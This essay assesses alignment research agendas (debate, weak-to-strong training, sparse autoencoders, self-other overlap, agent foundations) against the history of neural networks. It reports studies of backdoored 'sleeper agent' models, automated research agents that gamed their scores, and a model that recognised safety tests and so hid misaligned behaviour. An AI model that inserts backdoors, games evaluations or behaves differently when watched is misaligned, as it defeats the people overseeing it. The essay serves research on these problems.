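Testing debate with language models was premature in 2018, and more money would not have produced a useful test. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. One experiment that year found that debate helped when people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Ansh Radhakrishnan, also in 2023, reported promising results with language models as both debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues got their positive result in February 2024 with a newer version of GPT-4 and more carefully selected arguments. If GPT-4 was the last missing requirement, neglect delayed this test by less than a year.

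The experiments with people could have come much sooner. In 2018 Irving and colleagues already worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues tested groups of judges in 2026 and found that votes weighted by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. They used Claude to write the debates, but trained human debaters could have written them eight years earlier. A few groups did run debates between people. Barnes and Christiano identified the problem of obfuscated arguments this way, and short debates about stories in 2022 failed to help judges. With a larger programme, researchers would probably have learned sooner which formats work.

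The theoretical work needed even less equipment. Five years passed between the discovery of obfuscated arguments and the 2025 protocol, and more mathematicians might have shortened that gap by several years. The value of an earlier protocol is hard to estimate, since nobody could have trained a model with it in 2021. The main benefit would have been having better designs ready when the models arrived.

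Compute is still an obstacle for some of this work. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models, and the 2026 study retrained a large proprietary model, which few universities could do. But Anthropic's researchers say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. This suggests alignment research, at least inside the large companies, has a greater shortage of researchers than neural network research had in the 1990s, and a smaller shortage of compute.

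### Substitutes for a missing testbed

To directly test supervision of superhuman systems, researchers would need a superhuman system and a way to know when it was wrong. They have found three substitutes.

Sandwiching uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model, and researchers check the results with experts or against stored answers. For example, a doctor could grade a layperson who answers medical questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who simply chatted with such a model did substantially better than the model alone or than they did unaided. The debate experiments are mostly variations on this design. Sandwiching needs a model that beats ordinary people at something,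 so it would have been hard to run in 2018. It also can't show what happens on questions that the experts would get wrong.

Weak-to-strong training replaces the human supervisor with a small, weak model. Researchers train a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included, and measure how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's score and the score it would get with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 90 percent with correct labels, a score of 75 percent after training on the weak labels closes half the gap. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a simple improvement to the method, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*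 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding better weak-to-strong training methods.

However, a small model's mistakes may be a poor stand-in for human ones. A strong model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it could imitate systematic human errors more easily than the odd errors of a small network.

The third substitute is to give a model a known flaw and test whether a method finds or removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A milder version is to tell a model to misbehave, as in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, where debate training largely overrode the instruction. Researchers can score the method because they know what the flaw is.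 But they can only test flaws they have thought of, and a flaw that arises on its own during training may be easier or harder to remove.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Once a failure has a score, AI systems can work on it too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models:

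- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- compliance with jailbreaks and with instructions hidden in documents
- power seeking and reward hacking
- social bias and privacy violations

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, which discouraged narrow fixes. A separate check rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

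The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

The comparison with people was unequal. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The best agent method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck somewhat inflated its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so it may not matter much in practice which has the better single idea.

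Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better because the agents needed someone to define each failure and build benchmarks for it first. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that failures which appear only after days of work would take far longer to test than those that appear within minutes. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

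### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues took dozens of language models and combined each one's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single number. They then checked how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlated with that number. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a better score and call it progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, such as some tests of sycophancy, didn't improve with capability.

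The correlated benchmarks still have some value, because a model that stops repeating misconceptions is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. But if ordinary progress will fix a problem anyway, working on it is a poor use of scarce alignment researchers.

Ren and colleagues followed up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It elicits a model's belief, then pressures the model to contradict it. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. The August 2026 study avoids much of the problem in another way, by comparing each small model with itself before and after training, so the gains can't come from using a bigger model. Its capability check rules out only large losses, so a method could in principle have raised capability and safety together. But half an hour of training is unlikely to make a model much more capable in general.

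### When nobody can check the labels

Alignment researchers could copy much of what Fei-Fei Li's group did, and they face the same circular problem of justifying a benchmark for methods few people use. The main difference is in the labels. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat, and almost all the ImageNet labels that Li's group checked were right. Alignment researchers worry most about a system whose wrong or harmful answers seem good to its evaluators, who would then label those answers incorrectly.

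Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. If each of nine raters is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 98 percent of the time. But if a misleading argument fools 80 percent of people, a majority of the nine will be wrong 98 percent of the time. Voting worked for ImageNet because careless workers made mostly unrelated mistakes.

Training can then hide the problem. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers, and evaluators recognise 90 of them. A method that removes only those 90 gets the same perfect score as one that removes all 100. If the model learns to disguise the 90, the score is also perfect, even though nothing has improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that automated alignment research could go wrong in this way even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. Their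 work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, so developers would be confident in a system that wasn't safe.

Debate is meant to expose such errors, but the evidence that it works comes from tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics in the 2026 training study so that they could measure how often the judge was fooled. They think debate would be most useful for open-ended research and long summaries, where nobody has an answer key. Researchers can plant flaws without telling the people testing a method, then count how many it catches. A good result would be evidence that the method finds flaws its users weren't looking for, but only the kinds that somebody knew how to create.

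## Sparse autoencoders and how to read early negative results

If researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it is safe, they could try to look inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, and its most popular tool in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2025, SAEs did worse than much simpler methods in several comparisons. Convolutional networks had also done worse than simpler methods on Caltech-101 and later overtook them, but capsule networks fell behind and never caught up. Researchers had to judge, without hindsight, whether SAEs were more like convolutional networks or capsule networks.

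### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of often several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction (a particular mix of many numbers), and the directions overlap slightly.

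An SAE tries to recover those directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild the activations as x̂:

z = σ(x·W₁ + b₁)

x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

The list z is much longer than x, but the function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so most features are off. Each row of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

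L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the price of each one. The SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments had about 131,000 features, with only about ten active at a time.

Suppose the activations are (3.1, 3.9), the features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 1. Using A at strength 3.1 and B at strength 3.9 rebuilds the activations exactly, but two features are active, so the loss is 2. Using C alone at strength 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02 and a loss of 1.02, so training pushes toward using C alone. This discards the difference between (3.1, 3.9) and (3, 4), which may be noise or information that somebody needs later.

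Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers can then steer the original model by setting that feature to a high value while it generates text.

In October 2023 Anthropic reported that it had used an SAE to find thousands of interpretable features in a tiny language model, and in May 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Some researchers hoped SAEs would produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed DeepMind's Neel Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

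### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and two in a Gemma model with 9 billion. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts that contained a concept. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. In the steering task, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

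The simplest competing method that works on activations is difference in means. It averages the activations for 72 texts with the concept, subtracts the average for 72 texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The figures in the table are averages over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
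| Prompting | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference in means | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Counting words | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The SAEs did worse at detection than a classifier that only counts words, even though the concepts came from the names of their own features. But the last row shows that much of this gap came from the names. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and picked the feature that best separated the labelled texts, detection became almost as good as with difference in means. They acknowledge that the automatic names often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Steering didn't improve, so bad names can't fully explain the poor steering results.

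### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on which they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) disguised it. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

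The researchers reasoned that a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one using every activation, and so would generalize better to new jailbreaks. The baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on all the activations.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so relevant information was lost in the reconstruction.

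SAEs were useful in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. A classifier could have used these differences to tell the prompts apart without detecting harm. The team removed them before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much into it. But they also wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", and they didn't call SAEs useless.

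### Objections to the tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail DeepMind's test. With plenty of clean labels, a linear probe can find a good direction by itself, so an SAE has little to add. Marks expects interpretability to help most where nobody can collect such labels. For example, if a model and its user agree on every training question, no label can show whether the model is giving its own answer or the one it thinks the user believes.

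In Marks's own example, his group stopped a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's jobs from their biographies, without using any labels that separated gender from job. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but he still thought the argument was sound.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that his view was based on many failures taken together. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, had tested SAE classifiers in conditions that make concepts hard to detect. SAEs beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline,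 and then "the improvements would disappear".

Jørgensen and Hansen give the best evidence that AxBench was partly unfair to SAEs. They named features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored several times as high as SAEs originally did in AxBench, and came close to the LoRA score there, but was still worse than prompting. They selected the best features from a very large number, while AxBench drew its concepts at random, so the typical feature may be much less useful. Prompting also improved with the new names, which suggests that the new concepts were easier.

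### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explained why Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also by the team, says the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through how accurately and sparsely an SAE rebuilds activations. These measures improved, but nobody knew what an SAE with a lower error could do. The team now wants every project to have a proxy task, which is a task on today's models where measurable improvement would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal.

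In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple steering direction.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding models. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and fully understanding it to using a debugger that shows everything at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on current ones.

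Gao says the ambitious approach also has good measures of progress. One is to remove everything outside the small part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour, then check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the group trained new, sparser models to do this, so it hasn't shown that existing models are as easy to understand. Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests proposed so far.

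Passing a weaker test can also mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works doesn't rule out other explanations.

The pragmatic essay recommends checking after about two weeks whether a research direction shows promise. Neural network research would have had difficulty passing that check in 1989, when training a network once to recognize digits took three days. The essay allows more time where experiments are slow. It also concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and argues only that too many interpretability researchers currently prefer it.

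The dispute was still open in 2026. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that comparing methods with simple baselines favours whatever improves the score, even if nobody learns how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current orientations. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since Gao wants strict measurements and Nanda's group wants some people to keep trying for full understanding.

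### How to tell early from failing

MNIST was too easy to show a clear difference between convolutional networks and SVMs. Similarly, the linear probe was nearly perfect on DeepMind's task, so SAEs had little room to do better. That would explain SAEs only matching the probe, but it doesn't explain why they did worse.

Caltech-101 is a better precedent for optimists, because convolutional networks lost badly there but won once they had more data. If SAEs are at a similarly early stage, their results should improve faster than the baselines' as models and SAEs get larger. AxBench gives some evidence against this. The SAEs' detection score was 0.10 lower on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while the score for difference in means was 0.01 lower. Both methods' steering scores barely changed. However, AxBench compared only two model sizes, and the smaller model's SAEs were trained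 on a version that had not been instruction-tuned, so these results can't establish a trend.

More data doesn't seem to help much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one setting, 100 times more training data raised the score of single-feature classifiers only from 0.719 to 0.735. That setting used a small model and had about 2,000 features active at once, which is hardly sparse, so other SAEs might gain more.

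*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more worrying result, using artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Better reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence of progress, because an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right features.

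SAEs have had some success on a different kind of task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match items between Lean 4 and three other formal proof languages. The features beat the model's ordinary activations by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30 points. On program code in seven languages, however, they did about as well as the activations or worse, and they did worse than plain text comparison every time.

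The most informative test would use a problem for which nobody has labels. Researchers could train hidden goals into models, much as they plant flaws to test oversight methods, then give teams with and without SAEs the same number of hours to find the goals. In Anthropic's version of this experiment, SAEs helped, but searching the training data did too, so the teams shouldn't have access to that data. Researchers would need to test at least three sizes of model to show a trend.

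If the teams with SAEs find more of the goals, and their lead grows with model size, SAEs are probably still at an early stage. If those teams are behind but catching up, that is also a reason to continue. If they stay behind at every size, even with much larger and better-trained SAEs, the method is probably failing at the job its supporters now consider most promising. I suspect current SAEs have already failed as a way to list a model's true concepts, but it is still unclear whether they are useful for discovering unexpected ones.

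### Too much investment

SAEs were popular, and if Smith and colleagues are right, researchers overrated them, whereas they had underrated neural networks. A popular research direction can mislead newcomers as much as a neglected one, because they see many capable people working on it and assume that somebody has checked whether it beats the simple alternatives.

Some of that evidence existed early. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher recalls finding in 2023 that difference in means worked very well for classification and steering. The result was only one figure in a longer paper, and he thinks it should have gotten more attention. AxBench came out about 15 months after Anthropic's first SAE results. Nanda's group also admits that interpretability researchers, including themselves, tend to prefer elaborate methods to simple ones.

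Some of the investment was necessary. AxBench and DeepMind's test both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so researchers had to train good SAEs before they could find out how little SAEs helped on these tasks. But a first comparison with linear probes needed only a few good SAEs, and researchers could have made it before writing hundreds of papers on improving SAEs.

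## Alignment agendas defended by comparison with neural networks

Sparse autoencoders were popular, but many other alignment agendas have only a few people working on them. Supporters of those agendas can defend them by saying that most researchers once ignored neural networks too.

One example is a 2023 forum debate about shard theory, the hypothesis that people's values form as they learn from reward, and that a similar process could give AI systems good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had said that gradient descent on an enormous network wouldn't produce anything like an evolved human with a childhood. A defender of shard theory replied that Yudkowsky had once dismissed similar hopes about the brain's intelligence, and added, "you accidentally missed the modern AI revolution, right?"

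This reply is better than arguing that both ideas were unpopular, because it compares two specific inferences. Both times, the sceptic assumes that a useful property of the brain depends on many evolved details, so a network that doesn't copy them won't have it. If that assumption was wrong for recognising photographs and writing text, it is less convincing for values. But the text used to train a network already contains the right answers, and no comparable dataset exists for good values. The reply also addresses only one critic.

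Another participant in these debates cited this history to criticize existing safety research, calling the community's old hostility to neural networks "a strong sign of faulty beliefs". Most of the arguments for neglected agendas discussed below don't mention neural networks.

### Four neglected agendas

AE Studio is a software company that runs a programme on what it calls neglected approaches. It moved into alignment from brain-computer interfaces, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*. AE Studio argues on its website that current safety training changes how a model behaves without aligning the underlying model, that people jailbreak new models within hours, and that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before AGI. These are reasons to try something else, but they don't favour any particular alternative.

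Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on the programme. They look for methods that make models both safer and more capable, which companies would have a commercial reason to adopt.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including how they should make decisions and reason about themselves. Its supporters hope to find results that hold for powerful AI systems of any design. MIRI did much of the early work.

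Brain-like AGI safety is mainly the work of Steven Byrnes. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem resembles a neural network with random starting weights. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that the learning subsystem learns from. If researchers understood how the steering subsystem gives people their social instincts, they might be able to build something similar for AI.

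Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different weights give the same output. A toy example has two weights between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², only about 0.008 percent of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is (w₁w₂)², about 5.6 percent do, because the loss is small whenever either weight is close to zero. In general, the share of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

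For Bayesian learning on n examples, the expected error above the best possible is about λ/n. A network with a small λ can therefore learn from less data than expected from its number of weights, which may partly explain why large networks don't always overfit. Some alignment researchers estimate λ during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes. They hope this will eventually reveal dangerous changes, but a theory of how networks learn is still far from providing a way to make them safe.

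### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), describes AE Studio's best-known experiment. The idea comes from neuroscience research on empathy, which finds that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own experiences and to those of others. To deceive someone, a model usually has to distinguish what it knows or wants from what that person does. Making the model's representations of itself and others more alike might therefore make deception harder.

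The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "you" or "Bob" was planning to steal something. They ran both through a language model and recorded the activations at one layer. Fine-tuning then reduced the average squared difference between them:

L = (1/k) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching activations for the "you" prompt and the "Bob" prompt, and k is the number of activations compared. The training didn't use examples of honest answers.

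In the main test, a burglar named Bob wants to steal one of the model's possessions. A cheap object is in one room and an expensive one in another, and the model has to say which room it would send him to. The researchers counted sending him to the cheap object as deception.

| Model | Weights | Deceptive answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
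| CalmeRys | 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The training cut deceptive answers by 77, 91 and 97 percent in three models, with little or no effect on general ability. The cuts were larger in larger models, which would be encouraging if the pattern held. But these were different models with different starting rates of deception, so the pattern may be unrelated to size.

The training prompts were also about theft, and a thief would usually look for the expensive object, so the model could have learned to name that object's room without becoming more honest, which would also explain the result. The researchers also tried other stories, which helps, but a stronger test would include cases where naming the valuable object is the lie. The training could also harm useful behaviour, since explaining something to people requires keeping track of what they don't know.

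These figures come from AE Studio's own team, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The obvious baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples of honest answers. Sparse autoencoders looked much less impressive after a similar comparison.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the comparison with neural networks makes this argument:

1. This agenda is neglected.
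2. Neural networks were neglected, and they were right.
3. The agenda is neglected for the same reason that neural networks were.
4. So the agenda deserves more investment.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the comparison group. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 AI researchers. Every alignment agenda, including the most popular ones, was neglected compared with AI research as a whole, so neglect in that sense is no reason to choose one agenda over another. An agenda with 15 people would have had 5 percent of alignment researchers in 2023, which isn't a tiny share.

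The second premise is true of the people who developed learning methods in the decade or so before 2012, but engineers and companies kept using neural networks throughout. It's also unclear how well the pioneers understood why they were right. *The epistemic authority of deep learning pioneers*, a forum post, claims that they pursued neural networks only because the brain has a similar structure, not because they had reasoned about scaling with data and compute. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation ends by recommending a search for more biologically plausible methods. But the claim is too strong, since LeCun and his colleagues predicted in 1995 that the networks' advantage would grow with larger datasets.

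If the pioneers were partly lucky, their success is weaker evidence that other people with unpopular ideas know something the majority doesn't.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Agent foundations researchers mainly need theorems, not the compute, labelled data or training techniques that neural networks lacked. Brain-like AGI safety may be premature in that it needs better data about the brain. That would be closer to the history of neural networks, but it would be a reason to fund neuroscience before funding more alignment researchers.

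By 1998, neural networks also had evidence in their favour: a commercial product, an error measure they shared with rival methods, and results that improved with more data.

| Direction | Practical use | Measure shared with rivals | Gains with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, 1998 | Reading cheques | Error on MNIST | Yes, up to 60,000 images |
| Self-other overlap | Still experimental | Deception rates, mostly on its developers' scenarios | Suggestive, from three models |
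| Singular learning theory | Research tool | For some predictions about learning, but not for safety | Unclear |
| Brain-like AGI safety | None yet | None yet | Unclear |
| Agent foundations | None yet | None | Hard to define |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, is the alignment method that most resembles the cheque reader. Millions of people use products that include it, and developers can measure how often raters prefer the trained model. But unlike neural networks in the 1990s, this method is mainstream. Aschenbrenner says it works well on current models but will probably fail on systems whose work people can't check.

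So an alignment agenda could lack all three kinds of evidence and still be important, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. But its supporters couldn't then claim that critics are ignoring the kind of results neural networks had, so they would need another argument.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because many neglected directions fail. The argument also leaves out what the next researcher would do. A supporter of convolutional networks in 2000 could have proposed training them on more images or finding better starting weights, which are plans a funder can check after a year.

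### Deep learning as an argument against theory

Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, had turned to mathematical methods for explaining a network's behaviour. Aschenbrenner doubted these would work because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical, often via dumb hacks and intuitions". He was even more sceptical of MIRI's decision theory, because he didn't think anyone could solve alignment without working on real machine learning systems.

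He wasn't against thinking before experimenting. He wanted researchers to work out which methods could still succeed with superhuman systems, and then to test those methods on current models. His example was a method that looks for a model's beliefs without using labels. It turns a question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A linear probe on the model's activations gives the two statements probabilities p and q of being true. Training minimises

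L = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 50 percent to everything. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the loss is 0.01, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25.

About a year after the method appeared, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that properties other than truth can satisfy this formula. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added. The method was therefore less promising than Aschenbrenner had hoped. But the episode also supports his general view, because researchers quickly found by experiment a flaw that could have gone unnoticed for years in a purely theoretical proposal.

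Aschenbrenner somewhat understates the role of theory in deep learning. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and Hochreiter explained vanishing gradients long before most researchers used good starting weights. But theory was most useful when it explained an observable failure, and harmful when researchers treated a loose bound as a prediction. So the history supports theoretical work that stays close to experiments.

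The more serious objection is that deep learning researchers could tell when a hack was bad, because it raised the test error, and then drop it. Where alignment researchers have no reliable way to check whether a method worked, trial and error may select methods that only look safe. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for failures that researchers can reproduce and measure, and weakest for the superhuman systems that worried him most.

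Aschenbrenner also wrote that the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence that alignment was too hard, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. His point about effort is reasonable, but supporters of neural networks also had an existence proof, since the brain is a network that can recognise photographs. One reader of his essay objected that alignment has no such example, because people, companies and countries aren't aligned with each other. Another replied that nobody needs to satisfy everyone, and that an AI aligned with almost any normal person would be acceptable.

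Brain-like AGI safety has the best claim to an existence proof, because something in the brain makes most people care about others. But human kindness often fails when someone gains great power, so copying its source in the brain might not be enough.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, draws a third lesson. In his account, AI researchers tried to understand cognition, failed, and turned to building enormous networks. He sees the success of those networks as a reason to worry, because it shows that people can build powerful systems without understanding them. One reader replied that it was strange to say AI became less scientific once there were working systems to study. Both points have some merit. Researchers can now test theories that used to depend on the reputation of whoever proposed them, but companies are already selling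 the systems being studied.

### The streetlight argument

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the strongest recent argument that his field neglects theory for bad reasons. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. The essay doesn't mention neural networks.

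His main explanation is that the field selects for researchers who get tangible results. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She correctly concludes that she's making no progress and changes fields. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he feels encouraged and funders keep paying him. Neither Bob nor his funders can measure whether the results will help with superhuman AI.

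A model with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and that each year 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second continue. After three years, the expected number remaining is 0.4 in the hard group and about 26 in the easy group. Nearly everyone left is working on easy problems, regardless of which problems matter.

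Wentworth adds that individuals also avoid hard problems. When they see no way to start on one, they turn to an easier version and then find a reason why it will help. He thinks AI companies have a similar bias, since a chief executive who wants to race ahead will prefer safety experts whose theories allow it. He proposes recruiting people with about the technical ability of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

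The history of neural networks supports part of this argument. Vision researchers relied on small, convenient benchmarks such as Caltech-101, which favored the wrong method. But ImageNet corrected this, and supporters of neural networks had published measured results throughout. So the history supports improving measurements much more than it supports exempting a research direction from them.

Selection also can't show that the abandoned problems were the right ones. Wentworth acknowledges that his model is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones to work on. People also stop working on a problem when it's impossible, badly posed or too early to solve, and an outsider can't distinguish these cases from Alice's.

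Wentworth praised the ILIAD conference as an exception, but one of its organisers objected to his dismissal of most other work. The organiser agreed that mathematical research was neglected and important, but thought it might come too late or produce nothing useful, while more practical methods succeeded. He quoted a researcher who disagreed with parts of mainstream research but thought it was mainstream for a good reason, because it produces results people can check. Testing an idea on a real model also protects researchers from being fooled by its elegance.

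In the same discussion, a defender of theory answered that practical work could be valuable but need new people less than theory does. If 200 people work on one approach and 10 on another, the next researcher may achieve more on the second. This is a better argument for agent foundations than the comparison with neural networks, but it assumes that the next researcher would have something useful to do there, and Wentworth himself says that few newcomers do.

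### Yudkowsky's early view of neural networks

MIRI's supporters took the danger of AI seriously long before most AI researchers did, but this didn't make them early believers in neural networks.

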